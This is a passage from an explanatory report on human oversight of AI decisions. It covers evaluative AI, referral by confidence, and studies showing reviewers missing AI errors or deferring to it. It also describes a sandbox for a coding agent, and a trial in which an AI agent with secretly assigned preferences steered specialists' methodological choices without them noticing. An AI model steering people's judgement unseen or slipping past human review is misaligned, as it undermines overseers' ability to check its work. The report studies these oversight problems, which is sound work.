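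In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights three. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, and sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. They can then look at melanoma the same way, and they make the final diagnosis themselves. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer images.

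Miller includes the evidence against each option partly because of Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to an explanation and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate the evidence with a measure called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

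woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 10% of other lesions do, and 20% of the carcinomas itch but 40% of other lesions do. In natural logarithms, bleeding has a weight of log 4, or 1.39, and itching has a weight of log 0.5, or −0.69. If the two symptoms occur independently within each group, their weights add up to 0.69, which doubles the odds. A lesion that had a 25% chance of being a carcinoma (odds of 1 to 3) has a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3) if it both bleeds and itches.

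A system that recommends an answer would do this sum and report the result. An evaluative system can show the separate weights, so the doctor can correct them. Le and colleagues give the example of a model that treats dense hair around the lesion as strong evidence. The doctor knows that the hair is irrelevant and can, in effect, set its weight to zero.

### Experiments with evaluative AI

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 members of the public, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The researchers picked houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

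| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 | 17.9 |
| Evidence on the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 | 18.6 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. People who saw evidence on every price had the best score and took no longer than the others.

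However, when an AI is wrong half the time, any design that weakens its influence has an advantage. People who saw evidence on all three prices agreed with the AI's wrong answers 21 percentage points less often than people who saw its prediction, but they also agreed with its right answers 7 points less often. If these differences stayed the same with a better AI, hiding its prediction would lead people to give fewer right answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because some people who avoided the AI's wrong answer must have chosen the other wrong one.

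Evidence can be misleading too. In a follow-up with 95 new participants, everyone who saw evidence on all three price brackets put one house in the medium bracket instead of the high one, because the evidence pointed to medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. Participants used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate how likely each was to earn more than the median income, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some had no AI, and others saw a recommendation, the evidence, or both. Another group could press buttons to see the evidence for or against, which is closer to Miller's proposal because it leaves the person in control. This group did not do significantly better, and people made little use of the evidence. Miller had warned that people who ignore a machine's explanations may ignore its evidence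 too.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about doctors or judges. Miller designed his framework around the way experts think, but these participants were lay people guessing at house prices and incomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, found that this problem is common in the field and that about a third of the studies it covered used a simulated AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, which might explain why the two results differ.

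The usual approach still calls for caution. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, and people's overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Too many cases, and human error

Judgement support needs a person for every case, and some organisations have far too many cases for that. If a payments company handled ten million card transactions a day, and judging each one took 30 seconds, it would need more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Miller accepts this limit and recommends evaluative AI for fairly serious decisions that come up rarely enough for someone to explore the options. He thinks AI recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. He also expects his approach to take more mental effort, which people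 tend to dislike.

Even where there are enough staff, they will still make mistakes. Smithsonian Magazine reports an average human error rate of 3 to 5% on diagnostic images, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. A second opinion can catch some of these. A tool that waits for the person's questions may catch fewer than a second opinion would, since a doctor who never thinks of melanoma will not ask for the evidence on it. Miller's shortlist of likely conditions should help with this.

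I expect a shortlist to be less effective against prejudice. A judge who distrusts defendants from a certain neighbourhood can read balanced evidence and still give more weight to whatever counts against them.

### The ten-year forecast

In August 2025, Autor and Manyika wrote that AI was not ready for full automation of expert work and probably would not be, "in a meaningful sense", for most of the next decade. Less than a year and a half later, that forecast already looks too cautious for some tasks. Knowable Magazine describes AI in radiology as matching or exceeding the performance of human physicians. The forecast has held up better for whole jobs, which include much more than reading scans. According to the same article, the number of radiologists is expected to grow by 26% or more over the next three decades. But a radiologist's job can be secure even if there is no longer a good reason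 for a radiologist to read a particular kind of scan.

Some of Autor and Manyika's argument does not depend on the forecast. A person who has to take over when a system fails needs to be in practice and to understand the situation, however rare the failures are, and rarer failures make it harder to stay in practice. A tool can also be useful to an expert without being flawless.

Their point that experts know things outside the data is weaker, because AI can gather some of that information itself. AMIE, a Google research system they present as a good collaborator, already asks follow-up questions in chats modelled on a doctor's visit.

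Their advice to insist on AI that collaborates with doctors, lawyers and teachers instead of replacing them is the part that depends most on the forecast. They do not think collaboration is better in itself, and say it would be ridiculous to collaborate with a car's gearbox. By the same reasoning, it would make sense to automate the reading of a certain kind of scan if an AI could do it almost flawlessly without an expert standing by. Doctorow's complaint would still apply wherever employers kept a person in the process, because they could make that person work at the machine's pace and take the blame for its rare mistakes, however good it was.

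## The case for other controls: referral, full automation and institutional oversight

Output review and judgement support both rely on a person to make up for a system's faults. Some authors think safety should depend less on that person. They would rather have the organisation prove that the system works before using it, or let the AI decide the cases it handles best and leave the rest to people.

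### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues against relying on oversight by individuals. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he collected 41 documents from around the world on how people should oversee the algorithms governments use. They include laws, bills, official guidance, and papers on American risk scores used in criminal justice and child welfare.

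Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that an official has discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest the reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the other evidence.

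Green's first objection is that most research suggests people cannot do what these policies require. They often override good advice and follow bad advice, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers. Agencies also adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask those staff to find the algorithms' mistakes. Green cites one exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many erroneous scores.

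His second objection is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

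This second objection would apply even if reviewers caught every error. A police force could use accurate face recognition for surveillance that violates people's rights, and a reliable check on the matches would make the system harder to oppose.

### Evidence and approval before use

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. In the first stage, the agency reports on whether the algorithm is suitable. Some uses should be banned however accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software can make most of the decisions if two conditions hold: the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If neither condition holds, people should decide alone. If only one does, people should also decide alone, unless rigorous research shows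 that the algorithm helps them.

Where people and software will work together, the agency has to test them together. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public, because this is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would continue to monitor them after launch. When he wrote, he had found no policy that required such tests before deployment.

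In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the report. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The departments publish reports on how they would use the technology, and the council discusses the reports at a public meeting.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on the new system but not on the existing one. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make more accurate and fairer predictions than public servants. An agency whose staff make poor decisions could therefore keep relying on them for years while a better system waited for approval. A fairer test would also measure the staff's performance.

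### The MABA-MABA trap

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three law professors who disagree about how far to trust AI, also criticise lawmakers for adding a person and hoping for the best. They object to reasoning from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA), which can lead people to assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both and no new weaknesses.

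For example, driving software may follow the curves of a motorway well but cope badly with unidentified debris. If the driver has to take over when there is debris ahead, the handover can be sudden, like the one on Flight 447, but with far less time to react. American regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

Taking manual control can introduce errors. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed one helmsman to take over the steering from another without either realising. A notice showed which station was steering, but both men missed it because the type was so small. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died.

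Adding a human reviewer may also reduce errors but still leave too many. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not check, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. An audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer was involved. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so review may not explain all of the difference. To settle a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

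### Why the person is there

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers should start by saying what they want the person to do. They list nine possible roles:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for individual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected |
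| Accountability | Take legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help others use the system |

The role determines what the person needs. A clerk who is supposed to correct errors needs the power to change the result. A clerk who explains decisions needs to know how the system reached them, but may not need the power to change them. Someone whose only role is to take the blame needs neither that power nor that knowledge.

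The roles can also conflict. It may be right to keep human judges in charge of sentencing even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better, because defendants deserve a hearing and an explanation. Professionals who want to protect their jobs may claim they are needed to catch errors, even when better software would catch more.

Besides stating the human's role, the professors want lawmakers to consider the setting and regulate the whole system, including its displays, training and handovers. A rule for self-driving cars could require an alert and enough time for the driver to assess the road before taking control. American regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices already draws on research into how people work with machines. But such heavy regulation is easier to justify where failures can kill people than in settings such as a benefits office.

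Stating the official's role would also improve Green's tests. An experiment that measured only accuracy might show no benefit from an official whose job was to listen to applicants and explain decisions to them.

### Fixed limits instead of approvals

Some engineers who build AI agents now prefer fixed technical limits to repeated human approval. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a user who has to approve each one is likely to stop reading them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for adding a sandbox to its coding tool, Claude Code, in 2025. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files only in permitted folders and connect only to permitted websites. It has to ask the user before doing anything outside these limits.

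Fatigue does not affect a limit like this, though its designers have to specify in advance what it should block. It can stop an agent from deleting files in another folder, but it cannot be used to judge whether the agent's code is good or whether a lender was right to refuse a loan.

### Referral by confidence

The AI can also decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic triage* or, when a model learns which cases to pass on, *learning to defer*. The model estimates how likely the AI and the person each are to be right about a case, and the case goes to the one more likely to be right. To estimate this for the person, the model needs past cases with both the person's answer and the correct one.

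The simplest version of referral uses a threshold. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans, and its radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. The AI's confidence is calibrated, so it is correct on 95% of the scans where it is 95% confident. The clinic lets the AI decide whenever its confidence is at least 80%.

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI would get right | Radiologist would get right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
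| 95% | 600 | 570 | 480 | AI |
| 85% | 200 | 170 | 160 | AI |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 160 | Radiologist |

The AI alone would get 860 scans right and the radiologist alone 800. With referral they get 900, and the radiologist reads only 200.

But the scans that are difficult for the AI may be harder for the radiologist too. If she gets only 65% of them right, the total falls to 870. If she gets fewer than 60% right, the clinic would do better to automate everything. The threshold should therefore depend on her accuracy on the scans she would receive, which may be very different from her average accuracy.

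Accuracy is also a poor target when one kind of error is much worse than the other. At the imaginary airport, where 20 of 100,000 bags contain a weapon, clearing every bag would be right 99.98% of the time. If p is the chance that a bag contains a weapon, the expected costs are

- clearing the bag: p × (cost of a missed weapon)
- stopping the bag: (1 − p) × (cost of a needless search)

The machine should refer the bag only if the expected cost of the officer's decision, including the officer's time, is lower than both.

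### Automation, referral and assistance on the same task

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared these options in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI, GPT-4o, had no web access and gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

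In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability for 30 statements each. They did better than the AI only when its probability that a statement was true was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time. The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work and tested them on new participants.

| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
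| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

Referral did best, and showing people the AI's probability for the referred statements made no significant difference. When people judged every statement, the AI's help raised their accuracy, but they would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

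The main reason was people's overconfidence in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise people's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

Radiologists in an earlier experiment had the opposite problem. They gave the AI too little weight, though they were not overconfident in themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar still reached a similar conclusion about how to divide the work. They found that unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions better, the best design sends most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training people to reason about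 probabilities, or training AI to focus on information that the person is not already using.

Better AI reduces the benefit of referral. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. The best design would still refer 13.9% of them to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers did not rerun the experiment, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. GPT-5.6 Sol may also be more accurate than its score suggests, because 12 of the 20 supposed errors they checked were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

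On a task like this one, paying people to judge a seventh of the statements would be hard to justify for such a small gain. It might be worthwhile in medicine, where half a percentage point could affect many patients.

### When confidence misleads

Referral depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Crootof and colleagues warn that algorithms can fail after small changes in the task or setting, and that rare cases are especially hard for them because the training data contains so few. A scanner whose training data did not include a new kind of weapon might classify a bag containing one as harmless with 99% confidence, so the officer would never see the image.

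Recalibration can correct the AI's confidence when conditions change slowly, but it needs recent cases with known answers. The airport could get some by sending officers a random 1% of the bags the machine clears. If the new weapon were in ten bags a day, the sample would have about a 10% chance each day of including one. The airport would need about a week to have an even chance of finding the problem, assuming that the officer recognised the weapon.

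Even well-calibrated confidence is not enough to decide whether to follow the human or the AI. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further information, no fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions is reliable unless it always follows the same party.

Even a sensible rule, such as following whoever is more confident, can be less accurate than either the doctor or the AI alone. Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients an 84% chance of having a disease, while the AI gives 80 of them a 95% chance and the other 20 a 40% chance. Both are calibrated if 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20 are ill. The doctor is right about 84 patients and the AI about 88. The rule follows the doctor on the 20 and gets 84 right. If the doctor and the AI swap roles for another 100 patients, each gets 172 of the 200 right, but the rule gets only 168.

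The theorem does not rule out referral based on evidence about who does better on which cases. Referral worked in the fact-checking experiment, where that evidence was available. But a hospital that used the same threshold without testing it on its own doctors and patients could not be sure that referral would work there.

### Slow approval and the need for appeals

Green's proposal would require testing of this kind, but public approval takes time. The vendor may replace the model that the agency tested before a council has read the report, met and voted. Green also calls robust public participation in decisions about algorithms an "open challenge".

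The council could approve a use along with a minimum standard, and require a new vote only if an update falls below the standard or changes the use. The method in the fact-checking study could make updates quicker to assess. Once researchers know how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence, they can estimate the effect of a new model without another experiment on people. The study's predictions for the original model were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The agency would still need to check from time to time that its staff were responding in the same way.

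Approval in advance also does little for someone whose case goes wrong. The system may refuse the loan applicant whose file includes another person's missed payments with high confidence, so referral would not send her case to a clerk. A public vote on the lender's system would not correct her file either.

An applicant needs someone to appeal to, even if nobody reviews the other applications. Green doubts that appeals protect people well, because people have to know that they can appeal and may be harmed while they wait. In Michigan, the state took money from people who had not seen its questionnaire. An appeal would be more useful if the organisation made sure that people knew about the decision, delayed any penalty until they had had a chance to respond, and let the official hearing the case look beyond the file.

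## Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Output review works as a safety measure only if reviewers correct a fair share of the AI's errors. Wadden expects clinicians to do this, while Doctorow and Green doubt that most reviewers can. Judgement support has a similar problem, since the person deciding can still follow bad advice from the AI.

Reviewers may miss an AI's error because they follow its wrong answer, because they overlook something it failed to flag, or because they so seldom see errors. These problems often occur together, but a measure that helps with one may not help with another.

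### Following a wrong answer

Suppose a physician hears a normal heartbeat, the software labels it abnormal, and the physician agrees. The recording contained enough to get the right answer, but the label changed how the physician weighed it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency to stay closer to a suggested answer than the evidence warrants. In *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, the blogger behavioralengineer describes how a reviewer shifts from asking what the evidence supports to asking whether there is any reason not to approve.

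People were missing computers' mistakes before today's AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which correct computer advice helped physicians read electrocardiograms. When the advice was wrong, the physicians were far less accurate than they were with no advice.

Reviewers vary widely in how much they follow an AI. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts used an AI to help them mark arousals (brief disturbances) in sleep recordings. By the study's measure, they typically adopted about 46% of the AI's guidance, but individuals ranged from 10% to 78%. Some of those who relied heavily on the AI accepted its false alarms. A department that looks only at its average can therefore miss a reviewer who accepts far more than the rest.

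Reviewers also reject good advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, clinicians often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impression, and accept wrong ones that fit it. If so, reviewers are least likely to catch the errors they would have made themselves. At the imaginary airport, these were the cases where both the officer and the machine missed a weapon.

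### Missing what the machine did not flag

When screening software draws a box round a laptop but misses the knife beside it, the officer has no wrong answer about the knife to disagree with. The boxes also draw attention to the marked areas and, by implication, away from the rest of the image.

This response is sensible up to a point. The machine at the imaginary airport flags 90% of weapons, so only about 1 in 45,000 of the bags it clears contains a weapon, compared with 1 in 5,000 of all bags. But every weapon the machine misses is in a cleared bag, and those are the bags the officer has the most reason to check less carefully.

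A 2004 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues used test films with an unusually large number of cancers that the software had not marked. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* reports that experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

Omissions also take longer to check for. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but has to search the whole image to find something the AI failed to mark. Similarly, an AI's summary of a patient's record reads just as smoothly if it leaves out a penicillin allergy, and the doctor will notice the gap only by going through the record.

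### Missing errors because they are rare

People miss rare targets more often than common ones even when no AI is involved, a pattern psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

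A follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 traced the effect mainly to a shift in people's threshold. Their sensitivity, d′, stayed about the same, but they needed more evidence before saying a target was present. This is reasonable when targets are rare, because most suspicious shapes turn out to be harmless, but it is dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

The targets an AI's reviewer looks for are errors, so improving the AI lowers their prevalence. The figures below show the effect on 1,000 outputs if a reviewer missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers missed tools.

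| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 16% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 16 | 3 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 84 | 7 |
| Outputs read for each error caught | 12 | 143 |

The better AI is still safer, since three errors get through instead of 16. But the reviewer is almost twice as likely to miss each remaining error, and does the same amount of reading to catch a twelfth as many. These miss rates come from a search for objects, so they may not apply exactly to loan files or medical reports.

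Paying for this work also becomes harder to justify. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth mentions a paper on the "Human-AI contracting paradox", which suggests that paying someone to supervise an AI costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. In the example above, a bonus for each error caught would have to be about twelve times as large to reward the same effort.

Two other effects also make reviewers more likely to miss mistakes. *Vigilance decrement* is a decline in attention during long monitoring tasks. behavioralengineer cites research that finds a measurable loss within about 15 minutes, or within five when the work is demanding. The prevalence effect does not depend on tiredness in this way, so a rested reviewer can still have too high a threshold. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to check a system less often because it has usually been right.

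### An AI that fails during use

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether people notice when a medical AI breaks down (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They call their 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

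Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that they got worse over four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. The researchers also paired each sound in that block with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had failed.

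Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they use the AI's answer. It also let the researchers measure how well people did unaided.

| Block | AI's recommendations correct | Participants' final answers correct |
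|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60%, but below the unaided level |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50%, but below the unaided level |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, participants would have done better by copying the AI. Later they corrected some of its errors but would have done better without it. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block, so harder recordings do not explain the decline.

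In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they overruled it. They did so 58% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, people who judged first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right. The groups' scores followed significantly different patterns over the four blocks, but the gap in the last block is less certain. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. The result does not support cognitive forcing here, but it is only weak evidence that the technique does harm.

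The people who judged first had often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy stayed steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without being asked, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

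The early decline would have been hard for anyone to see. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She would expect to agree with the AI on about seven of ten recordings in the first block, six in the second and five in the third. Differences that small could easily be luck. In the last block, though, she would agree with it on only about two of ten.

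A hospital could detect the earlier decline by pooling cases. Across 1,000 recordings, her rate of agreement would fall from 74% to 56% between the first two levels of reliability, far more than chance could explain. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

The experiment has some limits. Few medical systems would go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and participants had no vital signs or patient to examine. The blocks also always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers both changed the AI's accuracy and mismatched the sound and picture, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

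### Experts with language models

A language model gives arguments as well as an answer, which may make its advice harder to resist. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. The researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, and they tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

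Each specialist analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end its advice programme for farmers. The analysis required four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that one choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip secretly decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had to argue honestly and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

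The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. The agent may have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

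The specialists' own accounts would not have revealed much of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) contrasts these results with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. In Baum and Laux's terms, the specialists could have reached a judgement by independent means, but they usually let the agent decide.

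Neither option was wrong, so this is not a failure to catch mistakes. Deferring on a close call does little harm and saves time. The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The danger is greater when many teams use the same model. If its output always favours the same method, their results may agree because of the model, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

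KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration probably matters little to the main result because the effect is so large.

In another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The trial did not test the course's effect, but the course clearly did not fully protect them from being misled by wrong advice.

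### When the reviewer knows less than the AI

In these medical experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and the participants had a fair chance of finding them. Reviewers may soon have to check AI outputs when no one knows the right answer and they don't have a fair chance of finding it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case the corrected solution matched the agent's answer, so a reviewer who simply overruled the agent would have replaced a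 right answer with a wrong one.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found faulty evaluations when experts re-graded models' answers. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study had a similar problem with mislabelled statements.

The errors that remain may also be harder to see. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For instance, two models used formulas for five-dimensional spacetime in a problem about four dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes. In one problem, it took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data the problem specified.

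When the AI is more reliable than the reviewer, a disagreement is therefore more likely to be the reviewer's mistake. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and a reviewer 90%, with independent errors and many possible wrong answers. They will disagree on about 12% of cases. The AI will be right in roughly 83% of these disagreements, the reviewer in 15%, and neither in the rest. Accuracy will fall to 90% if the reviewer always insists on their own answer, and stay at 98% if they always accept the AI's. To do better than the AI alone, the reviewer needs another way to find out which answer is right.

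The physicists could check the answers by working out the problems again, because each problem had a definite answer. Some other answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a programmer can run tests on code they could not have written. But a lender cannot easily check a decision to refuse someone a loan, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay it.

### What helps reviewers catch more errors

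Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. AHRQ PSNet's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024) summarises a medical commentary that calls for better design because human watchfulness is unreliable.

Planted errors, which an auditor could use to test reviewers, might also make reviewers better at catching mistakes. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, recommend exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice, and they consider how these might work for healthcare staff. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests something similar in response to the heart-sound study, and also recommends that organisations set thresholds at which the AI must defer. Both treat planted errors as a way to measure reviewers, and neither provides evidence that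 reviewers become better at catching real errors.

Planting errors might help reviewers catch real ones by making errors more common. For the AI that is wrong 1% of the time, adding 100 planted errors to every 1,000 real outputs would raise the share of errors to 10%. If reviewers' miss rate then fell from 30% to 16%, as Wolfe's figures suggest, they would catch 8.4 of the ten real errors instead of seven, a small gain for 10% more work. They would also object to more correct outputs, because more frequent errors would lower their threshold for objecting. A rise of one percentage point in the rate of wrong objections would affect about ten of the 990 correct outputs.

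An organisation that wants to measure reviewers' ordinary performance should plant errors rarely, so collecting enough data takes a long time. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, with an error planted in one of every 200, would need 400 working days to see 100 planted errors. Ten radiologists could see 100 between them in 40 days. Someone also has to remove each planted error before it affects a patient.

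Short practice sessions may be an easier way to adjust the threshold. In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people who had brief retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback kept a better threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. A hospital could run similar sessions using its software's known failures, which would also teach staff what those failures look like. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well this works for people who review AI, and the sessions would not help with a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

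Reducing reviewers' workload should help with fatigue, and behavioralengineer recommends short review sessions with protected breaks. Hallsworth cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to do a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. But the survey did not measure how many errors they missed, and Hallsworth also warns about reviewers who have too little to do. Adding a second reviewer may not help either. In a 2018 study that behavioralengineer cites, pairs who received no individual feedback detected fewer automation failures than people working alone, perhaps because each relied on the other.

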